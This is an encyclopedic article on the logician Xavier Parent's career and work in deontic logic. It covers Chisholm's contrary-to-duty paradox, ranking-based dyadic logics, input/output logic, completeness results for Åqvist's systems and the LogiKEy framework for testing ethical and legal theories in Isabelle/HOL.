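# Xavier Parent: the career and work of a deontic logician

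## Who is Xavier Parent, and what does a deontic logician study?

Xavier Parent is a French philosopher and logician who works on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Most of Parent's papers concern conditional obligations, which apply when some condition is met, such as the obligation to apologise if you have hurt a friend or to pay a fine if you return a library book late. Sentences expressing such obligations are common in law and morals, but logicians have found them surprisingly hard to formalise. Parent co-edited the two volumes of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* and has worked since 2021 at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna.

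### From Aix to Vienna

Parent came to logic through philosophy. Parent's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a first degree in philosophy from the University of Aix-Marseille I in 1991 and a master's in 1992. From 1995 to 1997 Parent was an attaché at the French embassy in Hanoi, developing links between French and Vietnamese regions. A postgraduate diploma followed at Aix in 1998, with a dissertation on the logic of obligations in time. For the next four years Parent taught propositional logic there as an assistant lecturer while writing a doctorate under the philosopher Pierre Livet. The examiners passed the thesis in 2002 with the highest distinction, and the Academy of Aix-Marseille awarded it that year's prize for the best thesis in the humanities and social sciences.

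Parent's thesis, *Non-monotonic logic and modes of argumentation*, brings together two fields whose researchers had begun to take an interest in each other. In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Non-monotonic logics allow this because people often withdraw conclusions, as when you expect a shop to be open at ten and then remember that it is a public holiday. Two chapters survey argumentation theory and non-monotonic reasoning. The third is about obligation, particularly in what the sociologist Erving Goffman called the remedial interchange, a small exchange in which people repair an offence. An apology does this after the event, and a request usually does it beforehand. The duty to apologise is an example of a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when somebody has violated another obligation. Parent complained that students of conversation wrote about such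 repairs "as if the intricacies of contrary-to-duty norms had never been heard of".

From 2002 to 2005 Parent held two research posts on EU-funded projects in the computer science department of King's College London, and worked with Andrew Jones on how software agents communicate. In *A Convention-based Approach to Agent Communication Languages*, Jones and Parent (2007) explained messages by public conventions, whereas rival accounts explained them by the sender's intentions or commitments. For example, a crew that hoists a certain sequence of flags has asserted that the ship is carrying explosives, even if the crew is lying, because the signalling code makes the act count as that assertion.

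Parent then returned to Aix as a guest researcher from 2006 to 2008, in a laboratory that Livet headed within the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Parent's longest post, from 2009 to 2019, was as a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at the University of Luxembourg, working with Leendert van der Torre. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) presented LogiKEy, a framework for testing ethical and legal theories on a computer, in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. After a year as a guest at another CNRS laboratory, the Gilles-Gaston Granger centre, Parent moved to Vienna in 2021 to work with the logician Agata Ciabattoni. In 2025 Parent obtained a habilitation in computer science, the French accreditation to supervise research, at Toulouse. TU Wien's staff page, *Xavier Parent*, lists a postdoctoral post in the Theory and Logic group.

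### Standard deontic logic and Jones's neighbours

The natural starting point for the subject itself is standard deontic logic, or SDL. Parent, van der Torre and Sun, in *Handout Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes from Luxembourg, present its key idea as an analogy between obligation and necessity. A proposition is necessary when it is true in all possible worlds, a possible world being a complete way that things could be. In SDL a proposition is obligatory when it is true in all the ideal worlds, those in which everything is as it ought to be. Write Op for "it ought to be that p", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". The two characteristic axioms are:

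- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Under axiom K, if "if p then q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too. This holds because if all ideal worlds satisfy both "if p then q" and p, they all satisfy q. Under axiom D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. This holds as long as there is at least one ideal world, since no world satisfies both p and its negation.

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that SDL cannot represent properly. It consists of four sentences about a man called Jones:

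1. Jones ought to go to the help of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

There is nothing odd about the story. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and a sensible one, since it would be worse to announce help and never arrive than merely to stay at home. Now let h stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most direct translation into SDL is Oh, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h, and a contradiction is five short steps away:

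1. From O(h → t), axiom K gives Oh → Ot.
2. With Oh, this gives Ot: Jones ought to tell them.
3. From ¬h → O¬t and ¬h, ordinary logic gives O¬t: Jones ought not to tell them.
4. Together these make Ot ∧ O¬t.
5. Axiom D denies exactly that.

In this translation, the "ought" governs the whole conditional in the second sentence and only the consequent in the third, but giving both sentences the same form does not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why, using a parallel story about a broken promise. If the second sentence becomes h → Ot, it follows from ¬h alone, because classical logic counts any conditional with a false antecedent as true. If the third becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from Oh alone, because any world in which Jones goes satisfies "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" for the same reason. Neither inference holds in English.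 Jones's staying at home does not settle what he should do about telling them if he goes.

Dropping axiom D and tolerating the conflict is not enough either. Ot and O¬t would both remain, though no reader thinks Jones faces a dilemma, and in any logic of this type two such obligations make everything obligatory. In *Handout Lecture 2*, van der Torre, Parent and Sun present a more careful repair, in which a necessity operator, □, governs both conditionals: □(h → Ot) and □(¬h → O¬t). The four sentences are then consistent, and none follows from the rest. But Oh and O¬t are both still derivable, and they combine into O(h ∧ ¬t), which means Jones ought to go and not tell them. Logicians call this sort of result the pragmatic oddity. In the promise story, it is an obligation to keep your promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

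Jones's case justifies rebuilding the logic because violation is a normal part of life under norms, and a good deal of law exists to determine what happens afterwards. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013), a survey chapter that Parent co-wrote, adds a reason from computer science. In a system of autonomous agents, each agent may follow a norm or violate it, so a usable logic has to cover both cases. A footnote in the chapter objects to the name "standard deontic logic" on the grounds that hardly anyone now treats it as the standard.

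### Ranking the worlds

Several philosophers, among them Bengt Hansson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis, attributed the problem to SDL's division of worlds into only two grades, ideal and non-ideal. Once Jones has stayed at home, every world still open to him is non-ideal, and SDL cannot rank these worlds. They therefore proposed ranking possible worlds by how good they are, using what logicians call a betterness relation. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) describes this ranking as running from the best worlds to the second-best and so on down.

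Conditional obligation then gets an operator of its own, O(B/A), which one reads as "if A, then B is obligatory". Its truth condition is short:

**O(B/A) is true when all the best worlds in which A holds are worlds in which B holds.**

Such a sentence is true if B holds in all the best worlds where A is true. In a plain obligation Oh, the condition is a tautology, so no worlds are excluded. Permission has a weaker test, since B is permitted given A if B holds in at least one of the best worlds where A is true.

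Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, applies this to Chisholm's story with a model of four worlds, one for each combination of going and telling:

| Rank | World | Does Jones go (h)? | Does he tell them (t)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | w1 | yes | yes |
| Middle | w2 | yes | no |
| Middle | w3 | no | no |
| Worst | w4 | no | yes |

The four sentences become Oh, O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h. Oh is true because Jones goes in w1, the best world overall. He goes in w1 and w2; w1 is the better of these, and there he tells the neighbours, so O(t/h) is true. He stays at home in w3 and w4; w3 is the better of these, and there he does not tell them, so O(¬t/¬h) is true. These three sentences hold at every world because the ranking does not change from world to world. The fourth, ¬h, holds at w3 and w4. All four sentences are therefore true together at either of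 those worlds, which makes them consistent.

The redundancy has gone too, since none of the four sentences follows from the others, just as in English. Swapping w3 and w4 in the table makes O(¬t/¬h) false while Oh and O(t/h) stay true. Swapping w1 and w2 instead makes only O(t/h) false, and moving w3 to the top, above w1, makes only Oh false. ¬h is false at w1, where the three obligations still hold.

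The old contradiction no longer arises because two familiar patterns of inference fail. One is factual detachment, the step from O(B/A) and A to the plain obligation OB. At w3 Jones has not gone, and O(¬t/¬h) is true, yet O¬t is false because he does tell them in the best world overall. The other is strengthening of the antecedent, the step from O(B/A) to O(B/A ∧ C). In this model Ot is true, but the obligation to tell them lapses under the condition that Jones stays at home. Parent points out that the treatment of Chisholm's story depends on both failures. They also make room for obligations with exceptions, which can lapse when more facts come in, and this connects the subject to the non-monotonic logics of the thesis.

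Losing factual detachment is still a real drawback. Suppose Jones is at home, deciding whether to telephone his neighbours to say he is coming. The logic includes "given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them", but we cannot infer from this that he ought not to tell them, even though he does not go. Anyone who wants logic to guide action will find this inadequate.

Parent's thesis addressed this point by suggesting that when people learn of a violation, they revise the ranking as little as they can until the fallback obligation holds without its condition. In the case of Jones, w3 would rise to the top and the other worlds would keep their order. He does not tell the neighbours in the new best world, so O¬t is true unconditionally. The thesis calls this the commutation approach because second-best worlds change places with best ones. It closely resembles Craig Boutilier's "natural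 revision", an existing theory of how to revise beliefs. A drawback is that, on the new ranking alone, Jones ought to stay at home, so one still needs the old ranking to say that he did anything wrong. Parent described the analyses as "still very preliminary" and returned to the idea in a 2003 journal article.

### Rankings and rulebooks

In much of his later work, Parent takes the ranking as given and studies what logic it produces. That depends on what one assumes about the ranking, for example whether any two worlds must be comparable, or whether betterness must be transitive, meaning that if one world is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Different requirements can validate different axioms, and matching axioms with rankings is a large mathematical task. The Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist had set out three such logics of increasing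 strength, called E, F and G.

Parent has also worked on a second family of logics, which use an explicit list of norms instead of a ranking. These logics are partly motivated by an old philosophical concern, which Broersen and colleagues state at the start of their survey, that norms are neither true nor false. An order to leave the room cannot be true, but it can be true that, according to the norms in force, John ought to leave the room. The best-known logic in this family, the input/output logic of David Makinson and van der Torre, therefore treats a conditional norm as a rule that pairs a condition with what it requires. The logician asks which obligations the rules yield for given facts.

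The two approaches have different logical consequences. In any ranking, the best worlds where A holds are worlds where A holds, so O(A/A) is always true. For example, given that Jones stays at home, he ought to stay at home. Many deontic logicians have been reluctant to accept this. A list of norms does not have this consequence unless someone adds the rule. A list can also contain two norms that contradict each other, as legal codes sometimes do, whereas O(B/A) and O(¬B/A) cannot both be true in a ranking that has a best world where A holds.

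The ranking handles violations more easily than a list of rules does. Jones's rulebook would have three rules: he ought to go; if he goes, he ought to tell them; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. If he stays at home and we apply every rule whose condition the facts meet, the output is that he ought to go and ought not to tell them. This is the pragmatic oddity again, and it includes an obligation to go when the facts already settle that he is not going. Reasoning from a list therefore requires some further way to filter the output.

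## What did Parent work on in Luxembourg?

Parent's ten years in Luxembourg began with a grant to study logics for systems of software agents that can follow or break explicit norms. Van der Torre, a professor of computer science there, builds formal models of how people and machines reason alone and together. Parent also taught a master's course on deontic logic every autumn from 2010 to 2018 and supervised three doctoral students day to day, with van der Torre as co-supervisor.

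In these years Parent worked on lists of norms, mostly with van der Torre, and on rankings of worlds, mostly alone.

### Input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre had published the first input/output logics in 2000. In these logics a norm is a pair (a, x), which one reads as "if a, then x ought to be", and a normative system is a set N of such pairs. One then asks whether x belongs to the output of N for a given set of facts A. The simplest way to calculate the output, which Makinson and van der Torre called simple-minded output, is:

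**out(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))**

Here Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A in classical logic. Working from the inside out, one draws all the logical consequences of the facts, collects the second half of every pair whose first half is among those consequences, and then draws the logical consequences of the collected halves.

Suppose N contains (a, x) and (x, y), where a is "you borrow a colleague's car", x is "you refill the tank" and y is "you keep the receipt". The only fact is a. Then Cn(A) contains a but not x, so only the first pair applies and the output is Cn(x). You ought to refill the tank, but the norm about the receipt does not apply because you have not refilled it yet. A different operation, reusable output, feeds outputs back in as inputs. The second pair then applies as well, and the output becomes Cn(x, y), so you ought to keep the receipt too.

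Two further operations add reasoning by cases. If N contains (a, x) and (b, x), and all you know is that a or b holds, simple-minded output yields only tautologies, because neither a nor b follows from the facts. An operation with reasoning by cases also yields x.

In the car example, neither method puts a itself in the output, so it does not follow from your having borrowed the car that you ought to have borrowed it. Makinson wanted to avoid the principle "if a, then a ought to be", which comes with every ranking. In *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, Parent (2011) mentions a limiting case, due to Audun Stolpe, that shows why this matters. If N consists of exactly the pairs (y, y), simple-minded output is just Cn(A), and the logic of norms collapses into classical logic.

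All these operations still need a filter to handle violations such as Jones's. Written as pairs, Jones's rulebook is (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). The first norm always applies because ⊤ is a tautology. Makinson and van der Torre's 2001 filter selects the largest subsets of N whose output is consistent with the input. If Jones stays at home, any subset containing (⊤, h) fails this test. The other two norms pass it together, and their output is ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. One cannot detach this unconditional advice from a ranking. However, the output no longer includes the obligation to go, so it doesn't show that Jones has done anything wrong.

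### Keeping track of earlier obligations

Reusing outputs also causes problems. Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, take an example from the philosopher John Broome in which you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. Reusable output and the ranking approach both yield an unconditional obligation to eat heartily, but someone who never exercises has no such obligation.

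Their solution carries the first obligation along with the second. From "you ought to exercise" and "if you exercise, you ought to eat heartily", one may infer only that you ought to exercise and eat heartily. In terms of pairs, the new rule derives (a, x ∧ y) from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y). Parent and van der Torre combined it with a rule that lets a norm apply under more specific conditions and a rule that replaces formulas with logical equivalents. They stated a completeness theorem for the three.

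The new rule would achieve nothing if one could still infer "you ought to eat heartily" from "you ought to exercise and eat heartily". So they gave up weakening, the principle that whatever follows logically from an obligation is itself obligatory. Giving it up also blocks Ross's paradox, which Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, describe as the odd inference from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail or burn the letter". A drawback is that a single norm to wash and dry the dishes no longer yields an obligation to wash them.

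Obligations also remain in force in this logic when they are violated. If Jones ought to go, he still ought to go even when he is not going. Parent and van der Torre defend this with the case of a man who ought to attend a meeting and has no intention of doing so, but can still reason that he ought to change his mind. The pragmatic oddity also remains, however. Given ¬h, the logic yields h, and the norm (¬h, ¬t) still applies when one adds h to the condition, so the new rule produces h ∧ ¬t, which means that Jones ought to go and not tell them. Aggregation therefore does not remove the need for a filter. Parent and van der Torre later put one into the output operation itself, and *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, which they published with their former master's student Maya Olszewski in 2024, extends this approach to permission and reasoning by cases.

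### Testing moral particularism

Parent's 2011 paper uses input/output logic in a dispute among moral philosophers. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that moral thought does not depend on moral principles. His main argument is that reasons change with context. For example, if I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you stole the book from the library.

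The philosopher John Horty had replied by building a formal theory in which reasons behave this way, although the theory consists entirely of principles. These principles are rules with exceptions, and some take priority over others. So one can accept Dancy's point about reasons and still believe in principles. Parent agreed, and added that violations produce the same effect, which neither Dancy nor Horty had discussed. Jones's obligation to go is a reason for telling his neighbours, but it stops being one when he stays at home.

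To cover exceptions and violations together, Parent added priorities to the filtered version of input/output logic. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints, which may include the facts.
2. Discard any set whose output is strictly less informative than another's.
3. Choose the highest-ranking sets that remain. One set ranks at least as high as another if, for every norm found only in the other, it has a norm of its own that is at least as strong.
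4. Remove the norms that make no difference to the output.

The conditions of the remaining norms are the reasons that count in the situation. For the stolen book, the norm about returning it to the library outranks the norm about returning it to you. Your theft is therefore a reason for me to take it to the library, and my having borrowed it from you doesn't count as a reason. Horty's theory gives the same result.

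The two theories differ when more than two norms conflict, which Parent illustrated with an example about chemotherapy. Let a be the medical data behind a treatment plan, b "the patient has chemotherapy on schedule" and c "a drug keeps the patient's white blood cell count at a safe level". The three norms, from weakest to strongest, are (a, ¬b), (a, b) and (b, c). Normally the doctor should keep to the schedule and give the drug. Suppose the patient is allergic to the drug, so that c is false whatever the doctor does.

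In Horty's theory, one goes through the norms step by step and discards any whose conclusion contradicts the facts. This eliminates (b, c), and (a, b) then defeats (a, ¬b), so the doctor should go ahead with chemotherapy. In Parent's version, the largest consistent sets are {(a, b)} and {(a, ¬b), (b, c)}. The second wins because it contains the strongest norm. Its output is ¬b, so the doctor should postpone the treatment. This seems the better advice, because going ahead would trigger the most important norm when nobody can comply with it.

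Parent's explanation is that Horty's method suits beliefs better than obligations. If students are usually adults and adults usually have jobs, then learning that a particular student has no job is no reason to doubt that the student is an adult. The student is an exception to the generalisation that adults have jobs. An obligation that a person cannot fulfil is different, because the person may still be able to avoid incurring it.

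Horty suggested rewriting each norm as a command to make a conditional true. With "see to it that if b then c", Horty's theory also recommends postponing. Parent objected that commands of this form also allow inferences backwards, from "not c" to "not b". Suppose I ought to wear a raincoat if it rains and my best suit if it does not, but my suit is in the laundry. The rewritten norms then imply that I ought to wear a raincoat, whatever the weather.

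There is still little evidence for Parent's version. Parent could think of only one pattern of obligations on which the two theories give different results, and admitted that the new version goes wrong in a case about belief. In that case, Beth has just joined Microsoft and has half a million dollars. The weak generalisation that Microsoft employees are millionaires should be overridden, because new employees have not had time to get rich, but under Parent's method it follows that Beth is a millionaire. Parent took this as further evidence that reasons for action and reasons for belief work differently, and ended by defending a middle position between particularism and the view that morality depends on principles.

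Parent has since linked this work to the question in AI ethics of whether a system could acquire moral knowledge from the bottom up, by learning from cases. The 2011 paper contains no conclusion about machines, and it mentions learning only in a footnote on Gilbert Harman's attempt to explain particularist reasoning through statistical learning theory. But if rules with exceptions can reproduce the way reasons shift from case to case, that shifting is not by itself an argument for building a learner without rules.

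### Which axioms go with which ranking?

In their 2014 paper, Parent and van der Torre also criticised the ranking approach for assuming, for example, that people can work out which option is best, or that two comparable worlds are either equally good or one is better than the other. Meanwhile, Parent was studying how much the logic depends on assumptions about the ranking.

A completeness theorem shows that a set of axioms is enough to derive every formula valid in a given class of models. In 1987 and again in 2002, Åqvist left open whether systems E and F are complete for rankings of worlds. Parent published a completeness theorem for system G in 2008, in the proceedings of a conference in Luxembourg, and settled the question for E and F in 2015.

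The word "best" is ambiguous. An A-world, meaning a world where A holds, is optimal if it is at least as good as every A-world, and maximal if no A-world is strictly better. Suppose you have promised Saturday to two different friends, can keep only one of the promises, and cannot compare the two outcomes. Both outcomes are maximal, since neither is worse than the other, but neither is optimal. If "best" means maximal, you ought to keep one promise or the other. If it means optimal, there are no best worlds, and "all the best worlds are B-worlds" is true for any B, so everything is obligatory.

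One would expect such different readings to produce different logics. But Parent, in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2014), found that the contrast matters less than it seems to, because in many cases the same axioms are complete on both readings. The three systems match up with rankings as follows, where P(B/A) means that B is permitted given A:

| System | Axioms | Condition on the ranking |
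|---|---|---|
| E | A common core, including O(A/A) | None |
| F | E, plus: if A is possible and O(B/A), then P(B/A) | Limitedness: if there are any A-worlds, some of them are best |
| G | F, plus: if P(B/A) and O(B → C/A), then O(C/A ∧ B) | Limitedness, transitivity and totality (any two worlds are comparable) |

The extra axiom of F rules out conflicts of obligation under any condition that can hold. It needs limitedness because, without a best A-world, B and its negation are both obligatory. If there is a best A-world, and all the best A-worlds are B-worlds, then at least one of them is a B-world, so B is permitted. Lewis objected to assuming that there is always a best A-world, since the worlds might get better without end.

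The extra axiom in G depends on the transitivity of betterness. Suppose some best A-world w satisfies B, and B → C holds in all the best A-worlds. Any best world where A and B both hold is at least as good as w, which is at least as good as every A-world. By transitivity, that world is also one of the best A-worlds, so it satisfies B → C, and since it satisfies B, it satisfies C. Without transitivity, we can't infer that it is one of the best A-worlds, and the argument fails.

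Perhaps the most surprising of the results concerns E. Parent, in *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F*, proves that requiring the ranking to be reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) or total makes no additional formula valid. The proof takes any ranking, however many gaps it has, and fills them without changing which sentences are true:

1. Replace every world by infinitely many copies, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.
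2. Count copy n of world v as at least as good as copy m of world w if v was at least as good as w to begin with, or if n is at least as large as m.
3. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so any two copies are now comparable. Each copy is also at least as good as itself.
4. If v was optimal among the A-worlds, all its copies still are, because the original comparisons carry over.
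5. If v was not optimal, there was some A-world w that it was not at least as good as. Copy n of v is then not at least as good as copy n + 1 of w, so no copy of v is optimal either.

The optimal worlds in the new ranking are therefore the copies of the old optimal worlds, so the same obligations hold. Any formula that fails in some ranking also fails in a total one, so requiring totality makes no additional formulas valid. The argument extends to F because the copying preserves limitedness, and to the other reading of "best" because optimal and maximal worlds are the same in a total ranking. It does not extend to G, since the copying can destroy transitivity.

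This partly answers the worry about comparability. People who believe that certain outcomes are incomparable and people who deny it can both use E or F, because no formula of the language distinguishes their views. Transitivity matters more, and some moral philosophers and economists have questioned it. In *A complete axiom set for Hansson's deontic logic DSDL2*, Parent (2009) gave a completeness theorem for rankings that need not be transitive. Parent later noted as a limitation that the theorem's language defines conditional obligation through a "choice operator" with a less natural meaning. Parent's two lines of work have also begun to connect. TU Wien lists a talk from February 2025 on a bridge between ranking-based logic and the filtered version of input/output logic.

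### Handbook, textbook and conferences

Parent edited the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* with Dov Gabbay, Horty, Ron van der Meyden and van der Torre. The first volume (2013) contains a chapter on input/output logic by Parent and van der Torre, and the second (2021) contains Parent's survey of ranking-based logics. Parent and van der Torre also developed the Luxembourg master's course into a textbook, *Introduction to Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2018). It covers standard deontic logic, the logic of conditional obligation and input/output logic, with soundness and completeness theorems for each and exercises for self-study.

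In September 2018 Parent, van der Torre, Benzmüller and Martin Theobald organised the Luxembourg Logic for AI Summit, or LuxLogAI, which drew 226 people. It combined a conference on rules and reasoning, a general AI conference and a summer school. Parent was general chair of the rules and reasoning conference. The summit led to a conference series called Declarative AI.

Parent's longest association is with DEON, the main conference in the field. In *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) trace its meetings to Amsterdam in 1991 and say it aims to bring logicians together with computer scientists, philosophers, linguists and lawyers. Parent published a first DEON paper in 2000, while a doctoral student, and has won the best paper award three times, in 2010 for the original version of the paper on particularism, in 2018 with Benzmüller and Ali Farjami,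 and in 2023 with Dominik Pichler. Parent co-chaired the programme committee for the 2014 meeting in Ghent and gave a keynote on the completeness results at Bayreuth in 2016.

Parent now sits on the DEON steering committee. Parent's curriculum vitae gives the term as 2024 to 2028, though Parent has elsewhere dated it from 2023 to 2027. Maranhão and colleagues do not list Parent on the committee in the 2023 proceedings.

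## What is LogiKEy, and what does Parent hold about ethics in machines?

LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering", is a method for testing ethical and legal theories with software built for checking mathematical proofs. A user writes down a logic of obligation, a set of norms and a concrete case, and existing programs search for contradictions and unwelcome consequences. Parent took up this work late in the Luxembourg years because Parent wanted to engage more seriously with computer science. Automatic provers already existed for SDL, but Parent saw that the logics of conditional obligation had none.

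### The work with Benzmüller and Farjami

The technique behind LogiKEy comes from Christoph Benzmüller. Around 2007, he and the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson began writing modal logics inside higher-order logic (HOL), as Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) recall in *Many Logics, One Methodology*. HOL is a classical logic that can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals, so it is expressive enough to describe other logics. In an early success, Benzmüller's prover LEO-II found an unnoticed inconsistency in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. The name LogiKEy dates from Benzmüller's time in Luxembourg, where Parent and van der Torre joined the project, according to Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*.

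Ali Farjami did a doctorate at Luxembourg under Parent and van der Torre from 2016 to 2020. Parent lists four joint papers as its outcome, including the one with Benzmüller that won the DEON prize in 2018. That paper translated into HOL a logic of conditional obligation by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, Parent's former colleague in London. A year later the three did the same for Åqvist's system E, and they began work on input/output logic with Paul Meder, a former master's student. Input/output logic was harder because its rules have no truth conditions to translate. The LogiKEy article, which Benzmüller and colleagues published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, combined this work into a general method.

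### System E inside HOL

To embed a logic semantically is to write its truth conditions as definitions in HOL. Each sentence becomes a property of possible worlds, namely the property of being a world where the sentence is true. "Not A" is then the property that a world has when it lacks A, and "A and B" is the property that a world has when it has both. Write R(w, v) for "w is at least as good as v". The conditional obligation O(B/A), which is true when all the best A-worlds are B-worlds, becomes:

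**For every world w: if A(w), and R(w, v) for every world v such that A(v), then B(w).**

The two conditions after "if" pick out the A-worlds that are at least as good as every A-world. The definition does not refer to the world at which one evaluates the obligation, so such an obligation holds at every world or at none.

The embedding takes about thirty lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks proofs step by step. Most of the automated reasoning uses two of its tools. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to several automatic provers, and Nitpick looks for a model in which the conjecture fails. Neither tool has deontic logic built in, so both unfold the definitions and work on the resulting HOL formula.

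An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Without faithfulness, Isabelle could prove obligations that do not follow in E, or some valid formulas of E would have no proof in HOL. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent proved on paper that their embedding of E is faithful, by matching rankings of worlds with HOL models that make the same formulas true. This doesn't rule out mistakes in the code, so the LogiKEy article also recommends benchmark tests. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto report that Isabelle can now check some faithfulness proofs, starting with simpler modal logics.

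The embedding is useful to logicians as well as to people who want to test norms. Isabelle proved, for example, that if betterness is transitive, then O(B/A) and the permission P(C/A) together imply O(B/A ∧ C). Nitpick then found a non-transitive ranking that satisfies this principle, so the principle is not equivalent to transitivity.

### Three layers and an ethical reasoner

LogiKEy has three layers on top of HOL: logics at the bottom, ethical or legal theories written in those logics in the middle, and applications to particular cases or machines at the top. Work can begin at any layer, and problems in a higher layer can require changes to a lower one. For example, if a case has an absurd result, the user may revise the norms or replace the logic. Benzmüller and colleagues wanted this freedom because they expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to continue for quite some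 time.

The layers also let people with different training work on the same project. In *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, a paper Parent was not involved in, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld reconstructed property disputes about the capture of wild animals. Lomfeld, a lawyer, contributed his theory of how courts weigh values such as freedom and security, and the other two, both computer scientists, encoded it.

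David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, rather than Parent, formalised the most ambitious ethical theory in the LogiKEy article, the Principle of Generic Consistency. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth proposed this principle as an improvement on the golden rule. His argument starts from the point of view of someone who acts. If I act for a purpose, I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. Every agent who acts for purposes can reason in the same way, so every such agent has this right.

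Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defined a right to something as an obligation on everyone else not to interfere with it. They combined the logic of Carmo and Jones with a logic for words such as "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. Isabelle verified the derivation, and they repaired some minor faults in the argument that the provers had exposed. Philosophers have disputed Gewirth's argument for decades, and a verified derivation does not end the dispute, because it shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises and the added axioms. A critic who rejects the conclusion must now identify a premise or axiom to reject.

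For the top layer, Benzmüller and colleagues propose an ethical reasoner for autonomous systems. A planner, which may be a neural network or a conventional program, suggests an action. Before the system acts, the reasoner uses the relevant data to check the suggestion against explicit ethical and legal theories, and returns a judgement with an explanation. A smart home, for instance, could use the reasoner to check whether its handling of personal data is legal.

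This design has the advantage that nobody needs to understand how the planner reached its suggestion. But it requires an accurate description of the action and the situation, because the reasoner can apply its norms only to the facts it receives.

### Must the company erase Peter's data?

The LogiKEy article tests SDL and system E on a case about data protection:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully, for example with the consent of the person concerned.
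2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.
3. If it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The first two norms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The third comes from elsewhere, such as a contract between the company and its customer. The three norms and the violation together have the same structure as Chisholm's story about Jones.

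Let l stand for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and e for "the company erases them". Leaving out the clauses that establish that the GDPR protects Peter, the SDL version is Ol, ¬l → Oe, O(l → ¬e) and ¬l. As in Jones's case, this leads to a contradiction, since the company both ought to erase the data (Oe) and ought not to (O¬e). In E the norms become Ol, O(e/¬l) and O(¬e/l), and the results are different:

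| Query | SDL | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Do the norms and facts have a model? | Nitpick finds none | Nitpick finds one |
| Can one derive a contradiction? | Yes, within milliseconds | The provers run out of time |
| Is there an obligation to kill Mary? | Isabelle proves that there is | Nitpick finds a counterexample |

Mary is unrelated to the case and appears only because, in classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, even a monstrous one. The time-out in the right-hand column would be weak evidence on its own, since the programs might have missed a proof, but Nitpick's model shows that there is none.

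Benzmüller and colleagues did not use Isabelle to check whether, in E, the company has an unconditional duty to erase the data, but we can work out the answer by hand. The duty to erase is conditional on the company having acted unlawfully, and E does not allow us to detach it, even though the condition is met. E instead yields an unconditional duty not to erase Peter's data. By the first norm, the company acts lawfully in all the best worlds. These worlds are therefore also the best of the lawful worlds, and by the third norm the company keeps the data there.

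A reasoner using E would therefore have to ask what the company ought to do given that it acted unlawfully. Adding further facts to the condition is risky, because strengthening of the antecedent fails. E does not guarantee that the duty to erase still holds if we also mention that Peter is on holiday. The example shows that E, unlike SDL, remains consistent after a violation, but not how a machine would get from E to a plain instruction.

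The logic of Carmo and Jones does better on this point. It has separate operators for what should ideally happen and what should happen once someone has violated a norm. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) used it to encode the duties of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. A provider must ensure that its system complies with the law and, in their encoding, must inform the authorities if it does not. They wrote the second duty as an ordinary conditional with an unconditional obligation in its consequent, as in the failed SDL version of the GDPR case. Isabelle derived the plain duty to inform the authorities, and Nitpick still found a model of all the norms and facts.

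### Objections and replies

Many researchers who represent knowledge in formal languages distrust HOL because it is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every HOL formula whether it is valid. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that writing an easy problem in a stronger language need not make it hard. A decidable problem in modal logic translates into a decidable fragment of HOL, and Isabelle can pass such problems to specialised solvers. Parent has proved that System E is itself decidable. But norms about all personal data or all agents need quantifiers, and this defence does not extend to every quantified version of these logics. For the versions it does not cover, Benzmüller and colleagues rely on how well the programs perform in case studies, and the data-protection case is tiny.

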